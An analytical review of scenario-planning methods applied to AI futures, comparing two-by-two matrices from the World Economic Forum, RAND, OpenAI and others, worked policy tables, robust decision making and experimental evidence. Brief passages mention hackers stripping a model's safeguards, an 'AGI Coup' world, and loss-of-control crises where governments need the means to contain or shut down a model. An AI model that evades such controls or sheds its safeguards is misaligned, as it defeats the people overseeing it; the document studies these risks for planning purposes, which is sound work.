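The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025) came out a month before its paper on jobs and was written for the same readers, companies planning for 2030. Its axes are the geopolitical context, from stable and rules-based to volatile and fragmented, and technology adoption. AI is the main technology in all four narratives, but none of them mentions AGI.

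| | Fast and widespread adoption | Slow and concentrated adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Stable geopolitics | Digitalized Order: growth above 4% a year | Cautious Stability: growth of about 2–3% |
| Volatile geopolitics | Tech-based Survival: brittle growth | Geotech Spheres: growth stalls or turns negative |

In Digitalized Order, the United States and China strike a "grand bargain" that stops the trade war from escalating, and falling costs spread new technology well beyond the leading firms. Wages still become more unequal. In Cautious Stability, trade recovers but AI disappoints, an AI stock bubble bursts, and many companies lose money on their investments.

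In Tech-based Survival, the world splits into rival blocs, and technology spreads quickly within each as companies automate to offset the cost of disruption. In Geotech Spheres, conflict gets worse and only a few large firms can afford advanced AI. Some workers gain bargaining power because companies are bringing production home without automating much of it, but inflation cancels most of their gains.

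These axes are fairly independent. Geopolitical conflict could speed up adoption by giving firms and governments a reason to automate, or slow it by cutting off access to technology and capital. The narratives include both mechanisms, so neither of the volatile cells seems far-fetched.

The adoption axis has a different flaw in that it combines speed with breadth, so it cannot represent technology that spreads very fast among a few big companies and hardly at all elsewhere. The Tech-based Survival narrative comes close to this case anyway, because large businesses pull far ahead in it.

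The axes match the two most popular answers in a summer 2025 survey that asked chief strategy officers which trends would most affect the strategy of multinational companies over the next five years. Of the 25 respondents, 18 (72%) chose the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies, and 13 (52%) chose geoeconomic fragmentation. Government intervention in the economy came next with 8, and nobody chose demographic shifts. The survey measured expected impact but not uncertainty, and the standard method requires both. The answers may also reflect the news that summer, when tariffs and AI launches made these the obvious choices.

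The World Economic Forum used workshops and consultations on the four worlds to identify nine "no-regret" moves, which are supposed to help a business in any of the four. They include stronger core operations, better geopolitical intelligence, more resilient supply chains and deeper partnerships. Few boards would have needed the matrix to agree to these. One of the more specific moves is to invest in adopting and scaling emerging technologies, but many companies in the Cautious Stability scenario regret having done so.

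A fall in AI share prices would be an unreliable signpost for that world, because investors can lose confidence while the technology keeps improving. A company would learn more by tracking how many of its suppliers and competitors use AI for work they used to pay people to do.

The matrix is now the Forum's standard format. The Forum's web page for the series, *Scenarios for the Global Economy*, lists a third "Four Futures" paper, on energy, and gives two "key dimensions" for each of the three. The growth figures in the first two papers are hard to reconcile. In the jobs paper, the best-prepared world with fast AI has global growth close to double digits by 2030. In this one, the stable world with fast adoption has growth of a little over 4% in the same year. A company that used both would need to know why they differ. Part of the reason is probably that the jobs paper varies how quickly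 AI improves, while this one varies how quickly firms adopt it.

### Five stories on a map

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations built from its nine parameters. It uses two axes only to show readers how the scenarios relate. The vertical axis is the speed of AI progress, and the horizontal axis is how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. The team says that it hasn't defined the axes precisely and that the positions are approximate.

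In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data, investment dries up, and smaller, cheaper models spread to phones and laptops. In Big AI, agents become very capable, governments and investors turn against open models, and a few American companies end up in control. Every scenario has a year-by-year storyline and more than one ending.

Drawing the axes after writing the scenarios means that nobody has to invent a story for an unlikely corner. But plotting a scenario as a single point can hide large differences between its endings. The Plateau has two endings that belong at quite different heights on the vertical axis. In one, progress stays slow and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. In the other, one company's final huge training run succeeds, a rival soon publishes a comparable model, and hackers strip out its safeguards.

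### What people believe about AI

Two other matrices have an axis for public attitudes. One is in *The future of AI in the world of work* (2024), by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, unions and other groups in the European Union. The matrix crosses geopolitical tensions with the social acceptance of AI in 2035. Neither axis is about what AI can do. In the scenario with low tensions and high acceptance, "Artificial Intelligence for all", the fast rollout of AI is one of the shared challenges that persuade countries to cooperate and adopt common standards. The rollout therefore helps cause the low tensions, which may be realistic but makes it harder to see what would have happened with a slower rollout.

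*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses a much less common pair of questions: whether advanced AI systems will be conscious, and whether society will believe that they are. The four scenarios are named after the possible results of a medical test. In a true positive, AI systems are conscious and people treat them as *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter morally. In a false positive, people treat them this way although they are not conscious. In a false negative, the systems are conscious but people do not treat them as moral patients, and in a true negative, they are not conscious and people do not treat them as if they were.

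People living in one of these worlds might never find out which one it was. A society with a true positive and one with a false positive hold the same belief and could pass the same laws, so ordinary signposts are useless for telling them apart unless researchers find a reliable test for consciousness.

People should also want the axes of this matrix to be linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will be conscious. If society is equally likely to believe in AI consciousness whether or not it is real, it has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it has an 80% chance of believing when the machines are conscious and a 20% chance when they aren't, its chance of being wrong falls to 20%. In a normal planning matrix, a link that strong would be a reason to change the axes. Here, research on consciousness is valuable because it could strengthen the link.

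### Comparing the axes

The table sets these six matrices beside the two from earlier sections. There are certainly others.

| Matrix | First axis | Second axis | Horizon | Where AGI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frase | Abundance or scarcity | Equality or hierarchy | Open | Assumption: machines replace all necessary labour |
| OpenAI | Timelines | Takeoff speed | Open | Axis: when it arrives and what follows |
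| *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* | Whether AI is conscious | Whether society believes it is | Open | Assumption: "advanced" AI exists |
| EESC | Geopolitical tensions | Social acceptance of AI | 2035 | Absent from the axes |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation of development | Who gains power | Open | Assumption, though in two worlds development stops |
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed of AI progress | Concentration of development | About 2029 | Part of an axis, from plateau to takeoff |
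| World Economic Forum, economy | Geopolitical context | Technology adoption | 2030 | Absent |
| World Economic Forum, jobs | AI advancement | Workforce readiness | 2030 | AI progress is an axis, with no threshold for AGI |

Most of the sixteen axes fall into four kinds. Five are about the speed or strength of AI: both of OpenAI's, one from each Forum paper and one from Özcan and colleagues. Four are about who holds AI or benefits from it, and two are about relations between states. Two are about how ready society is, or three if a belief about machine consciousness counts as readiness. Frase's axis for natural resources and the axis for whether AI is conscious don't fit any of the four kinds.

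The two axes for relations between states measure general tension, including trade wars and armed conflict. They don't measure whether governments cooperate on AI, which GO-Science treats as one of its six critical uncertainties. Two countries could be on terrible terms and still agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

Speed is at least two different things as well. AI can become very capable long before most firms rely on it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review from April 2026, report how far apart AI researchers placed the two in a survey from 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap comes from how the survey worded its questions, and forecasts of AGI have moved much closer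 since. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone using Frase's matrix, because he assumes the later event. (Pavel and colleagues cite the same survey for a 50% chance of machines "automating all human tasks" by 2047, which runs the two together.)

In both its papers, the Forum, writing for business, paired a technology axis with one about the conditions companies operate in. Two papers in one series are weak evidence about business forums in general, so they don't show that each type of organisation has its favourite axes. Governments seem less attached to the two-by-two format. GO-Science works with six uncertainties, RAND needed four outcomes, and Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, has four scenarios but no crossed axes. AI is everywhere in at least two of those scenarios, so all four could easily come true together.

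Safety groups' preferences are even less clear. OpenAI is a developer, and the Centre for Future Generations writes for policymakers. Both chose the speed of AI as an axis, which fits safety researchers' attention to takeoff, but the Forum chose it too.

The axes of a matrix are easier to predict from how it treats AGI than from who drew it. The matrices from Frase, RAND and the paper on consciousness all assume very advanced AI, and none has an axis for speed. Their axes cover who will own the AI, who will gain from it, or what people will owe it. Four of the other five matrices have a speed axis. This is partly because planners who assume that AGI arrives have less need to ask how fast it is coming. Most of these matrices therefore offer little help to a reader who is unsure about both kinds of question. The matrix by Özcan and colleagues comes closest, with one axis for each.

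None of the matrices in the table uses the difficulty of alignment as an axis, although AI governance researchers regularly list it among the most important uncertainties. RAND's coalition scenario assumes that developers solve alignment. A matrix that crossed the difficulty of alignment with centralisation would look quite different from RAND's. If alignment is easy and one actor leads, the future depends on what that actor wants. If it is easy and many actors have AGI, criminals will have obedient systems too. If it is hard and one actor leads, a single mistake could be fatal for everyone, but that actor could also prevent it by deciding to stop. If it is hard and many actors are racing, all of them have to stop to prevent such a mistake.

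The Forum and RAND probably left out alignment because of who their readers were. The Forum's readers run companies and can do little about alignment, while RAND was writing for people who think about national power. OpenAI had more reason than anyone to include it, since its argument for short timelines depends on using the time during takeoff to make AI safe.

### Matrices beside single trajectories

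Writers on AGI more often attract attention with a single detailed story than with a matrix. When Pavel and colleagues introduce their own grid, they mention three earlier scenarios, none of which is a matrix: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and others.

It is hard to say exactly how rare matrices are by comparison. The review by Sarma and colleagues covers scenario analysis alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but it isn't systematic and so can't supply a reliable count. Most of the literature consists of blog posts, forum discussions and independent reports, which academic indexes don't cover. (Language models wrote most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

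The review sorts disagreement about AGI into three cruxes: how far current methods can go, how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and how fast takeoff will be. All three are about speed or strength. The review then describes three archetypes, each a typical combination of positions on these cruxes, instead of crossing them in a grid. Two RAND reports less than a year apart organise the future of AGI in ways that barely overlap, because one group wanted to know when and how AGI might come and the other who would gain from it.

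A single trajectory is usually more detailed than a matrix, because its writers can spend all their pages on the dates, actors and causes that the Forum's narratives mostly lack. But readers may remember one vivid path and forget the alternatives, and detail makes any path seem more likely than it is. Özcan and colleagues combined some of the detail of a single trajectory with some of the range of a matrix by writing five trajectories that each branch near the end, though this made their document much longer.

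Matrices can also make planners spend time on futures they would rather skip. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue. They accept that another "AI winter" is possible but don't develop that scenario in detail. Both Forum papers had to describe a world with slow AI because it was one end of an axis. After the breakthroughs of 2026, a hard technical ceiling looks much less likely than it did when those papers came out, but slow adoption is still quite possible. A labour ministry could easily neglect it if it read only stories about takeoff.

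Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners instead choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and above all those for which nobody has prepared. Defence ministries already do this when they plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government that used this rule on RAND's grid wouldn't give all eight worlds equal attention. If it already had staff working on rivalry with China but none on The AGI Coup, it could start with The AGI Coup.

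## Testing decisions against the four worlds, and the evidence that it helps

Once the four stories are finished, planners use them to compare their options. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, describe scenarios as "wind tunnels" in which an organisation tests whether its strategies can withstand a turbulent environment. Planners look for a *robust* strategy, one that does acceptably in every world rather than very well in only one.

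### A table of options and worlds

Wright and colleagues put the scenarios across the top of a table and the options down the side. One row is for the current business idea, so managers have to test it along with the alternatives.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied workshops in which American transport planners filled in a table like this. The researchers organised the workshops and built four scenarios with the standard two-axis method. Each expert joined a group that considered one scenario, and spread 100 points over a list of proposed highways, ports and rail lines according to how useful each would be in that world. Each expert also had to veto one to three projects as wasteful. The groups then compared results, calling a project robust if it was useful in all or most of the scenarios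 and wasteful in none, and contingent if it was useful in some and wasteful in others. The compulsory veto is a good idea because people who like a project seldom volunteer the circumstances in which it would fail.

Suppose a labour ministry is choosing between three policies. It scores each one from 0 to 10 on how well it would protect household incomes in each of the World Economic Forum's four worlds for jobs. The scores here are invented.

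| | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress | Worst score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Subsidised adoption of AI | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Income support | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 22 |

Subsidised adoption does very well if workers have the skills to use AI, and very badly if they don't, because the ministry is then paying employers to replace them. Income support does best when many people can't find suitable work. Retraining isn't the best policy in any of the four worlds, but its worst score is 5, compared with 4 for income support and 1 for subsidised adoption. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid a disaster would choose retraining.

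The scores are worth debating as much as the choice. Wages fall in most sectors in Supercharged Progress, so somebody might give income support a 6 there instead of a 4. Income support would then have the highest total, 24, although retraining's lowest score would still be higher than income support's.

### Goodwin and Wright's ranking procedure

Few groups could defend the difference between a 5 and a 6. Paul Goodwin and George Wright devised a procedure that needs only rankings, which Wright and colleagues give in six stages:

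1. Formulate the scenarios.
2. Formulate the objectives that the strategy should achieve.
3. Design alternative strategies.
4. For each objective, rank the strategies within each scenario from best to worst.
5. For each objective, rank all the combinations of strategy and scenario from best to worst.
6. Add up the ranks for each strategy, and provisionally select the one that performs best.

The ministry has already completed the first three stages, and its only objective is to protect household incomes. In stage 4, subsidised adoption ranks first in the two worlds where workers are ready and last in the other two. Income support ranks the opposite way, and retraining ranks second in all four.

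Stage 5 ranks all twelve combinations in one list, with subsidised adoption in Supercharged Progress first and subsidised adoption in the Age of Displacement last. If combinations with equal scores share the average of their places, each policy's ranks add up to 26, so stage 6 ends in a three-way tie.

The tie is a coincidence of these numbers, but it shows that a policy with two excellent results and two terrible ones can get the same sum of ranks as a policy with four decent results. A ministry that cares about the worst case has to check each policy's worst result separately.

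A sum of ranks can also change when the group adds an option it would never choose. Suppose the ministry adds a row for its current policy, which scores 3 in every world. The current policy beats subsidised adoption in the two worlds where workers aren't ready, which pushes each of those two results four places down the list. The total for subsidised adoption rises from 26 to 34 while the other two stay at 26, so it drops to third place although nobody has learned anything new about it. Ranking is a sensible way to start a discussion among people who distrust scores, but Goodwin and Wright's word "provisionally" is important.

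### What "robust" leaves out

If we add a fifth world, in which machines do nearly all paid work, retraining scores 0 there because there are hardly any jobs to train for. Subsidised adoption scores 3, since employers need no encouragement. Income support scores 4, because it is the right kind of policy but the ministry can no longer pay for it out of taxes on wages. The worst score for retraining falls from 5 to 0, while the worst score for income support stays at 4. Income support now has the highest worst score, and also the highest total.

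The first four worlds haven't changed. A "robust" decision is robust only to the worlds in the table, and planners who use the word should name those worlds. Frase built his whole matrix on the fifth world, so it isn't an exotic addition.

The choice of policy also depends on the decision rule. Another common rule is to pick the policy whose largest *regret* is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's score in a world and the best score any policy gets there. Across all five worlds, the largest regret is 4 for retraining, 5 for income support and 6 for subsidised adoption, so a ministry using this rule would stay with retraining. Retraining is useless in the fifth world, but its regret there is limited because no other policy does well either.

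No group can list every world, so it makes sense to choose options that are easy to change. For rare events with a high impact, Wright and Goodwin recommend checking whether an option is flexible, diversified and insurable. An option is flexible if the organisation can scale it up or down later. Wright and colleagues add that a robust strategy will probably include some spare resources, and suggest writing get-out clauses into contracts. The labour ministry could buy training a year at a time and set up a payment system for income support before it needs one, so that it would lose much less if the fifth world began to appear.

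### "No-regret" moves

The World Economic Forum's 2025 paper on the economy lists nine "no-regret" moves for business, a typical product of this kind of exercise. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, define a no-regret choice as one that is useful whatever future arrives and never backfires. By this definition, investing in emerging technologies is doubtful, and so are other moves on the Forum's list. Deeper partnerships could backfire in either of the worlds with volatile geopolitics if the partner is in a rival bloc. More resilient supply chains would help at least a little in all four worlds, but backup suppliers cost money that a company in a stable world would rather spend elsewhere.

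Moves that work in every world tend to be obvious, so an options table is often more useful for finding contingent moves, which an organisation can prepare now and start when a signpost appears. The labour ministry, for example, could design its subsidy for adopting AI now and launch it only when surveys show that most workers can use the tools.

### Whether to give the worlds probabilities

Intuitive logics planners usually leave out probabilities, but the ranking of the ministry's options depends on them. If we leave out the fifth world and assume that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely whether or not workers are ready, the average score is 5 + *r* for retraining, 1.5 + 7*r* for subsidised adoption and 7 − 3*r* for income support, where *r* is the chance that workers are ready.

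| Chance that workers are ready | Retraining | Subsidised adoption | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 55% | 5.55 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Retraining has the best average only if *r* is between 50% and about 58%, so anyone who is confident that workers will or won't be ready should expect another policy to do better.

Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) give opponents of probabilities a good reply in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. They argue that people can legitimately assign probabilities only when they can list all the possibilities. If the ministry gives its four worlds 25% each, nothing is left for a fifth that it hasn't thought of. It could reserve a share for "none of these", but it wouldn't know how to score its policies there.

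People can also use a low probability as an excuse to ignore a risk. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below once in 100,000 years. Such a system treats a low estimate based on good data the same as one based on near-total ignorance. Ignorance about advanced AI is considerable, and experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude.

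People who favour weighting scenarios by probability point out that a ministry has to divide its budget somehow, and any division implies a view of what is likely, even if nobody puts numbers on it. Mengesha and colleagues prefer unweighted scenarios, but they concede that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden weighting. They mention 15 planning scenarios that the US government used to work out what its emergency services needed. Twelve were about terrorism, and the resulting list of needs was skewed towards it.

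I̶n̶ practice, a group can use probabilities to find out what its choice depends on, without trusting any particular estimate. The ministry doesn't have to agree on *r*. It only has to ask whether *r* is clearly below 50% or clearly above 58%. If the group can't agree even on that, retraining is a reasonable choice. If it settles on 70%, retraining costs 0.7 points on average compared with subsidised adoption, which is the price of avoiding a score of 1 or 2. Officials can debate whether that insurance is worth buying, and it is a much better debate than one about which story feels most convincing. (The calculation treats *r* as fixed, although a large retraining programme would presumably raise it.)

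### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

In *robust decision making*, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, analysts start with a plan and search for worlds in which it would fail. A group with a matrix works in the opposite order, choosing its worlds first and then testing its options in them.

Analysts build a computer model of the problem and run it thousands of times, each with a different combination of assumptions. They mark the runs in which the plan misses its target and look for what those runs have in common. Then they change the plan to deal with that weakness and search again. Nobody has to estimate how likely any of the runs is until the end, when decision-makers know which conditions to worry about.

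As an invented example, the labour ministry might run its retraining plan through 10,000 combinations of how fast employers automate, how many new jobs appear, how long courses take and how the economy grows. Suppose the plan fails in 1,500 of them, and in 1,300 of those, employers automate more than 8% of jobs a year while new vacancies appear for fewer than a third of the people displaced. Course length hardly affects the result. Knowing the conditions that accompany most of the failures, the ministry could add income support that starts automatically when vacancies fall below a set level, and run the model again.

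A search like this could have found the fifth world only if the model allowed automation to go that far. If the modellers had assumed that machines could never do more than half of all jobs, no number of runs would have found it. This is a weakness of models, since a story can include something that nobody knows how to model. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) cites a comparison of 22 scenario studies in which none of the exercises based on models included any surprises.

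Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of robust decision making to AI crises without using a simulation. They criticize governments for ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those at the top of the list. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as was common with COVID-19.

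The team collected four kinds of scenarios: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. It made them as varied as possible instead of choosing the most likely ones. It also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

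Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule applied to the same ratings. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities effective enough to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of a model qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. A government that looked only for no-regret measures could therefore coordinate well but lack the means to shut down a model.

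These results come from a pilot in which the team itself rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it rightly treats the rankings as tentative. The finding that 12 of the 13 would need preparation before a crisis is more believable, because it doesn't depend on small differences between scores. Loss of control looked especially demanding, since some of those scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

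### What the experiments have found

Researchers have seldom tested whether any of this leads to better decisions. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues call experiments on scenario planning extremely rare, and don't think any has combined a random sample of the right people with random assignment to groups. Most of the experiments have used students.

Paul Schoemaker published the best-known experiments in 1993. Two of them tested whether scenarios affect how confident people are in their forecasts. MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, giving a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios counteract overconfidence through another bias, the conjunction effect. If a detailed story makes an unusual outcome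 seem more likely, people widen their range to include it.

This idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is weak. Schoemaker didn't assign the students randomly, and some questions had little to do with business, such as how many medals a country would win at the next Olympics. Kuhn and Sniezek, who did use a control group, found the opposite in 1996. Psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues later ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's and failed to reproduce his result.

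Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied the *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. For example, people may approve a plan when told it saves 80% of jobs but reject it when told it loses 20%. The experiment randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it raised students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Schoemaker's, but people who have just worked through an elaborate process may feel that they decided well even if they didn't.

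The study by Phadnis and colleagues is more relevant to real planning because its participants were experts, including chief executives of transport firms and managers in government agencies, and the host agencies planned to use their advice. It consisted of three one-day workshops. Experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, after working with one, and after hearing about all of them.

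Working with several scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. In the second workshop, at an ocean port, their average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. But 198 of their 285 judgements changed in some way, and the average stayed stable because increases and decreases in confidence largely cancelled out.

Experts who worked with a single scenario tended to shift their judgements to fit it. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments that were wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Part of this pattern was inevitable, because the same experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful. Still, an agency that gives each department only one of its four worlds should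 expect different advice from them. Experts who were certain at the start were the least likely to change their judgements, changing 37% of them, compared with 71% for the whole group.

The third workshop comes closest to testing whether scenarios lead people to robust options. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for investing in 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23% and the share for the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%.

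None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some of the change in recommendations might therefore have come from a day of discussion with other experts rather than from the scenarios. People also give slightly different answers when they fill in the same questionnaire twice. The statistical tests treated the 351 pairs of recommendations in the third workshop as independent, although each expert supplied 13 of them, so the published significance levels overstate how certain the results are. The shift of 15 percentage points towards flexibility is encouraging, but nobody knows how much of it the scenarios caused.

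In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had participants play a business game over several rounds, which they could win only by abandoning a strategy that had stopped working. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to it. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had been very successful. This result and the stubbornness of the most certain experts in the transport workshops suggest that scenarios are least effective for the people who most need to change their minds.

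The most recent experiment, by Derbyshire and colleagues, tested the words "probable", "plausible" and "surprising" on 264 people recruited online, who estimated high and low values for British house prices and for deaths from COVID-19 in England. For house prices, with a simple set of driving forces, the average gap between the high and low estimates was about £66,000 for "probable" values, £100,000 for "plausible" ones and £174,000 for "surprising" ones. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers, and call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By this measure, the gap was wider for "surprising" values than for "plausible" ones by 0.66 across all the house price answers, but by only 0.29 for COVID-19 deaths. The gap was slightly wider for "plausible" house prices than for "probable" ones, by 0.27, but for deaths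 the difference wasn't significant.

A wider range isn't necessarily better, though. The experiment didn't test whether people who considered surprising house prices would make better decisions about buying a house.

### What the reviews conclude

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies of scenarios and found "little compelling evidence to support the significant claims often made" about their benefits. It found only one study that measured the effect on an organisation's performance. In that study, firms that used scenarios in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, had higher profits and returns on capital. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong firms may simply be more likely to have the time and money for scenario planning.

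The agency's review was more positive about learning. At a series of workshops for a Californian water agency, for example, managers and others came to understand the challenge of climate change better, and changed their views on how to respond. (Robert Lempert of RAND, one of the developers of robust decision making, led the review. He had a professional interest in an alternative to ordinary scenarios, though also a good knowledge of their faults.)

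The review finds that managers may reject a scenario if it contains a threat to which they have no workable response. The ministry would be tempted to remove its fifth world as unrealistic, because the best available policy there scores 4 out of 10. Retraining would then become "robust" again. The review also cites a study of 20 sets of scenarios about American national security, which found that nearly all of them extended current concerns. Testing options against such scenarios would mostly confirm that the options suit the present.

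Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013) conclude in *Does the intuitive logics method* that the basic method doesn't directly address improving decisions, only the other two common aims of scenario work. Of the recent additions they review, only Goodwin and Wright's way of evaluating options does. The paper therefore calls "scenario planning" a misnomer, because the method mostly lacks planning. This conclusion is based on what the method is designed to do, and the paper didn't measure how well people decide with or without it.

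In their 2019 review of methods for very messy problems, Wright and colleagues set a higher standard. They want a method to have a sound theory behind it, since success stories alone are poor evidence that it works in general, and to end with definite actions, people responsible for them and a date for reporting back. They conclude that intuitive logics can be a useful tool, particularly alongside other methods for structuring problems. A table of scores meets only part of that standard, since the ministry could agree that retraining is the most robust policy without giving anyone the job of running it.

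How well a group carries out the process probably matters too. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, watched groups of MBA students build scenarios and found the work much harder than the literature suggests. He concluded that rushing it is likely to produce superficial scenarios made of factors everyone already knows, and that groups need an experienced facilitator throughout. If he is right, a disappointing result from a brief experiment may be weak evidence about a four-month project. But practitioners could easily use the same argument to dismiss any bad result, so a direct comparison of short and long exercises would make it more convincing.

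### Tests on questions about AI

These experiments were about business forecasts, transport projects, house prices, a pandemic and a simulated industry, and none asked participants to make a decision about AI. Mengesha and colleagues did work on AI, but they tested how a government might rank its capabilities, not whether officials who used the ranking would prepare better for a crisis.

The existing results may not carry over to planning for AGI. The transport experts knew their region well and were judging things like roads and ports, which they had seen succeed and fail before. Officials who plan for AGI have no comparable experience, so a vivid story might influence them more. But many people who work on AI already have very firm views about timelines, and the most certain participants in the transport workshops changed their judgments least.

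An experiment on AI would be quite easy to design. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, and gave them a decision tool with either scenarios or forecasts. Researchers could run a similar experiment with officials deciding how to spend a budget for retraining or AI safety. Comparing scenarios with forecasts is fairer than comparing them with no help, because most officials would otherwise use forecasts. The researchers could then test which group's choices worked better in a world neither had seen, such as the one with hardly any paid work.

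## What more than two dimensions add

A two-by-two matrix shows only two of a planning group's uncertainties on its axes, so it can hide many of the possible scenarios.

### How many worlds fit in one cell

Suppose a group has *n* uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes. Together they make 2ⁿ possible worlds. The group can choose its two axes in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways. Whichever pair it chooses, each cell contains 2ⁿ⁻² worlds, one for every combination of outcomes on the remaining uncertainties.

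| Uncertainties | Possible worlds | Possible pairs of axes | Worlds in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 512 | 36 | 128 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 91 | 4,096 |

With fourteen uncertainties, each with two poles, a matrix that uses two as axes leaves the other twelve open, so the story in each cell is one of 4,096 that would fit it. If the group had voted for a different pair of axes, it could have drawn any of 90 other matrices.

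The problem is smaller than these numbers imply, because many of the 4,096 worlds differ only in ways that don't matter to the decision, and many others are nearly impossible. If the two axes strongly influence the other twelve uncertainties, one story can represent most of its cell quite well. The problem becomes serious when a decision depends on three or more uncertainties at once.

Suppose a treaty to pause AI development can succeed only if there are few developers, the major powers cooperate, and inspectors can detect secret training runs. If each condition has an independent 50% chance, the treaty works in one world out of eight. A matrix that crosses the number of developers with cooperation has one promising cell, and whoever writes that cell's scenario decides how good detection is. The treaty seems to work in one world out of four if the writer assumes good detection, and never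 if the writer assumes poor detection. Either way, a government using the matrix would not learn that it should fund research on detection.

### From one dimension to fourteen

In his review for Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke compares AI scenarios built from different numbers of dimensions, or strategic parameters. The simplest use only one. For example, the economist Anton Korinek varied the time until AGI to produce three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five.

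*Core Views on AI Safety*, published by Anthropic, also uses a single dimension, the difficulty of making AI safe. Anthropic wanted to develop better techniques for making AI systems safer and better tests of how safe they are, and it considered how each would help in an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, the techniques help developers train beneficial systems, and the tests show that those systems are safe. In the intermediate one, the techniques may be what prevents a catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, the techniques fail, and the tests help convince everyone else that the problem can't be solved. One dimension was enough because Anthropic was planning for itself and had a clear idea of which uncertainty mattered most to its research.

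Katzke combines these two dimensions into a grid with nine cells. Keeping three values on each side preserves the middle cases, which a matrix with two extreme poles leaves out. The grid also shows why dimensions need to be considered together. Most people would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, AGI might do so much good that five years is better than 20. (Katzke offers this only as a hypothetical example.)

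He thinks people can reason directly about every combination only up to about four to six dimensions, depending on how many values each has. Hua and Belfield reached that limit with five dimensions when they studied how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Four of the dimensions had three values each: the most important input to AI progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of leading actors. The fifth had six values and covered whether those actors were companies or states and whether they competed or cooperated. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

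Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each dimension separately, which takes 18 assessments instead of 486. This is a sensible way to save work if the dimensions affect the law independently. But competition law might work under fast development by many companies, or slow development by a few, yet fail if a few companies developed AI very quickly. Someone who examined speed and the number of actors separately could easily miss this failure.

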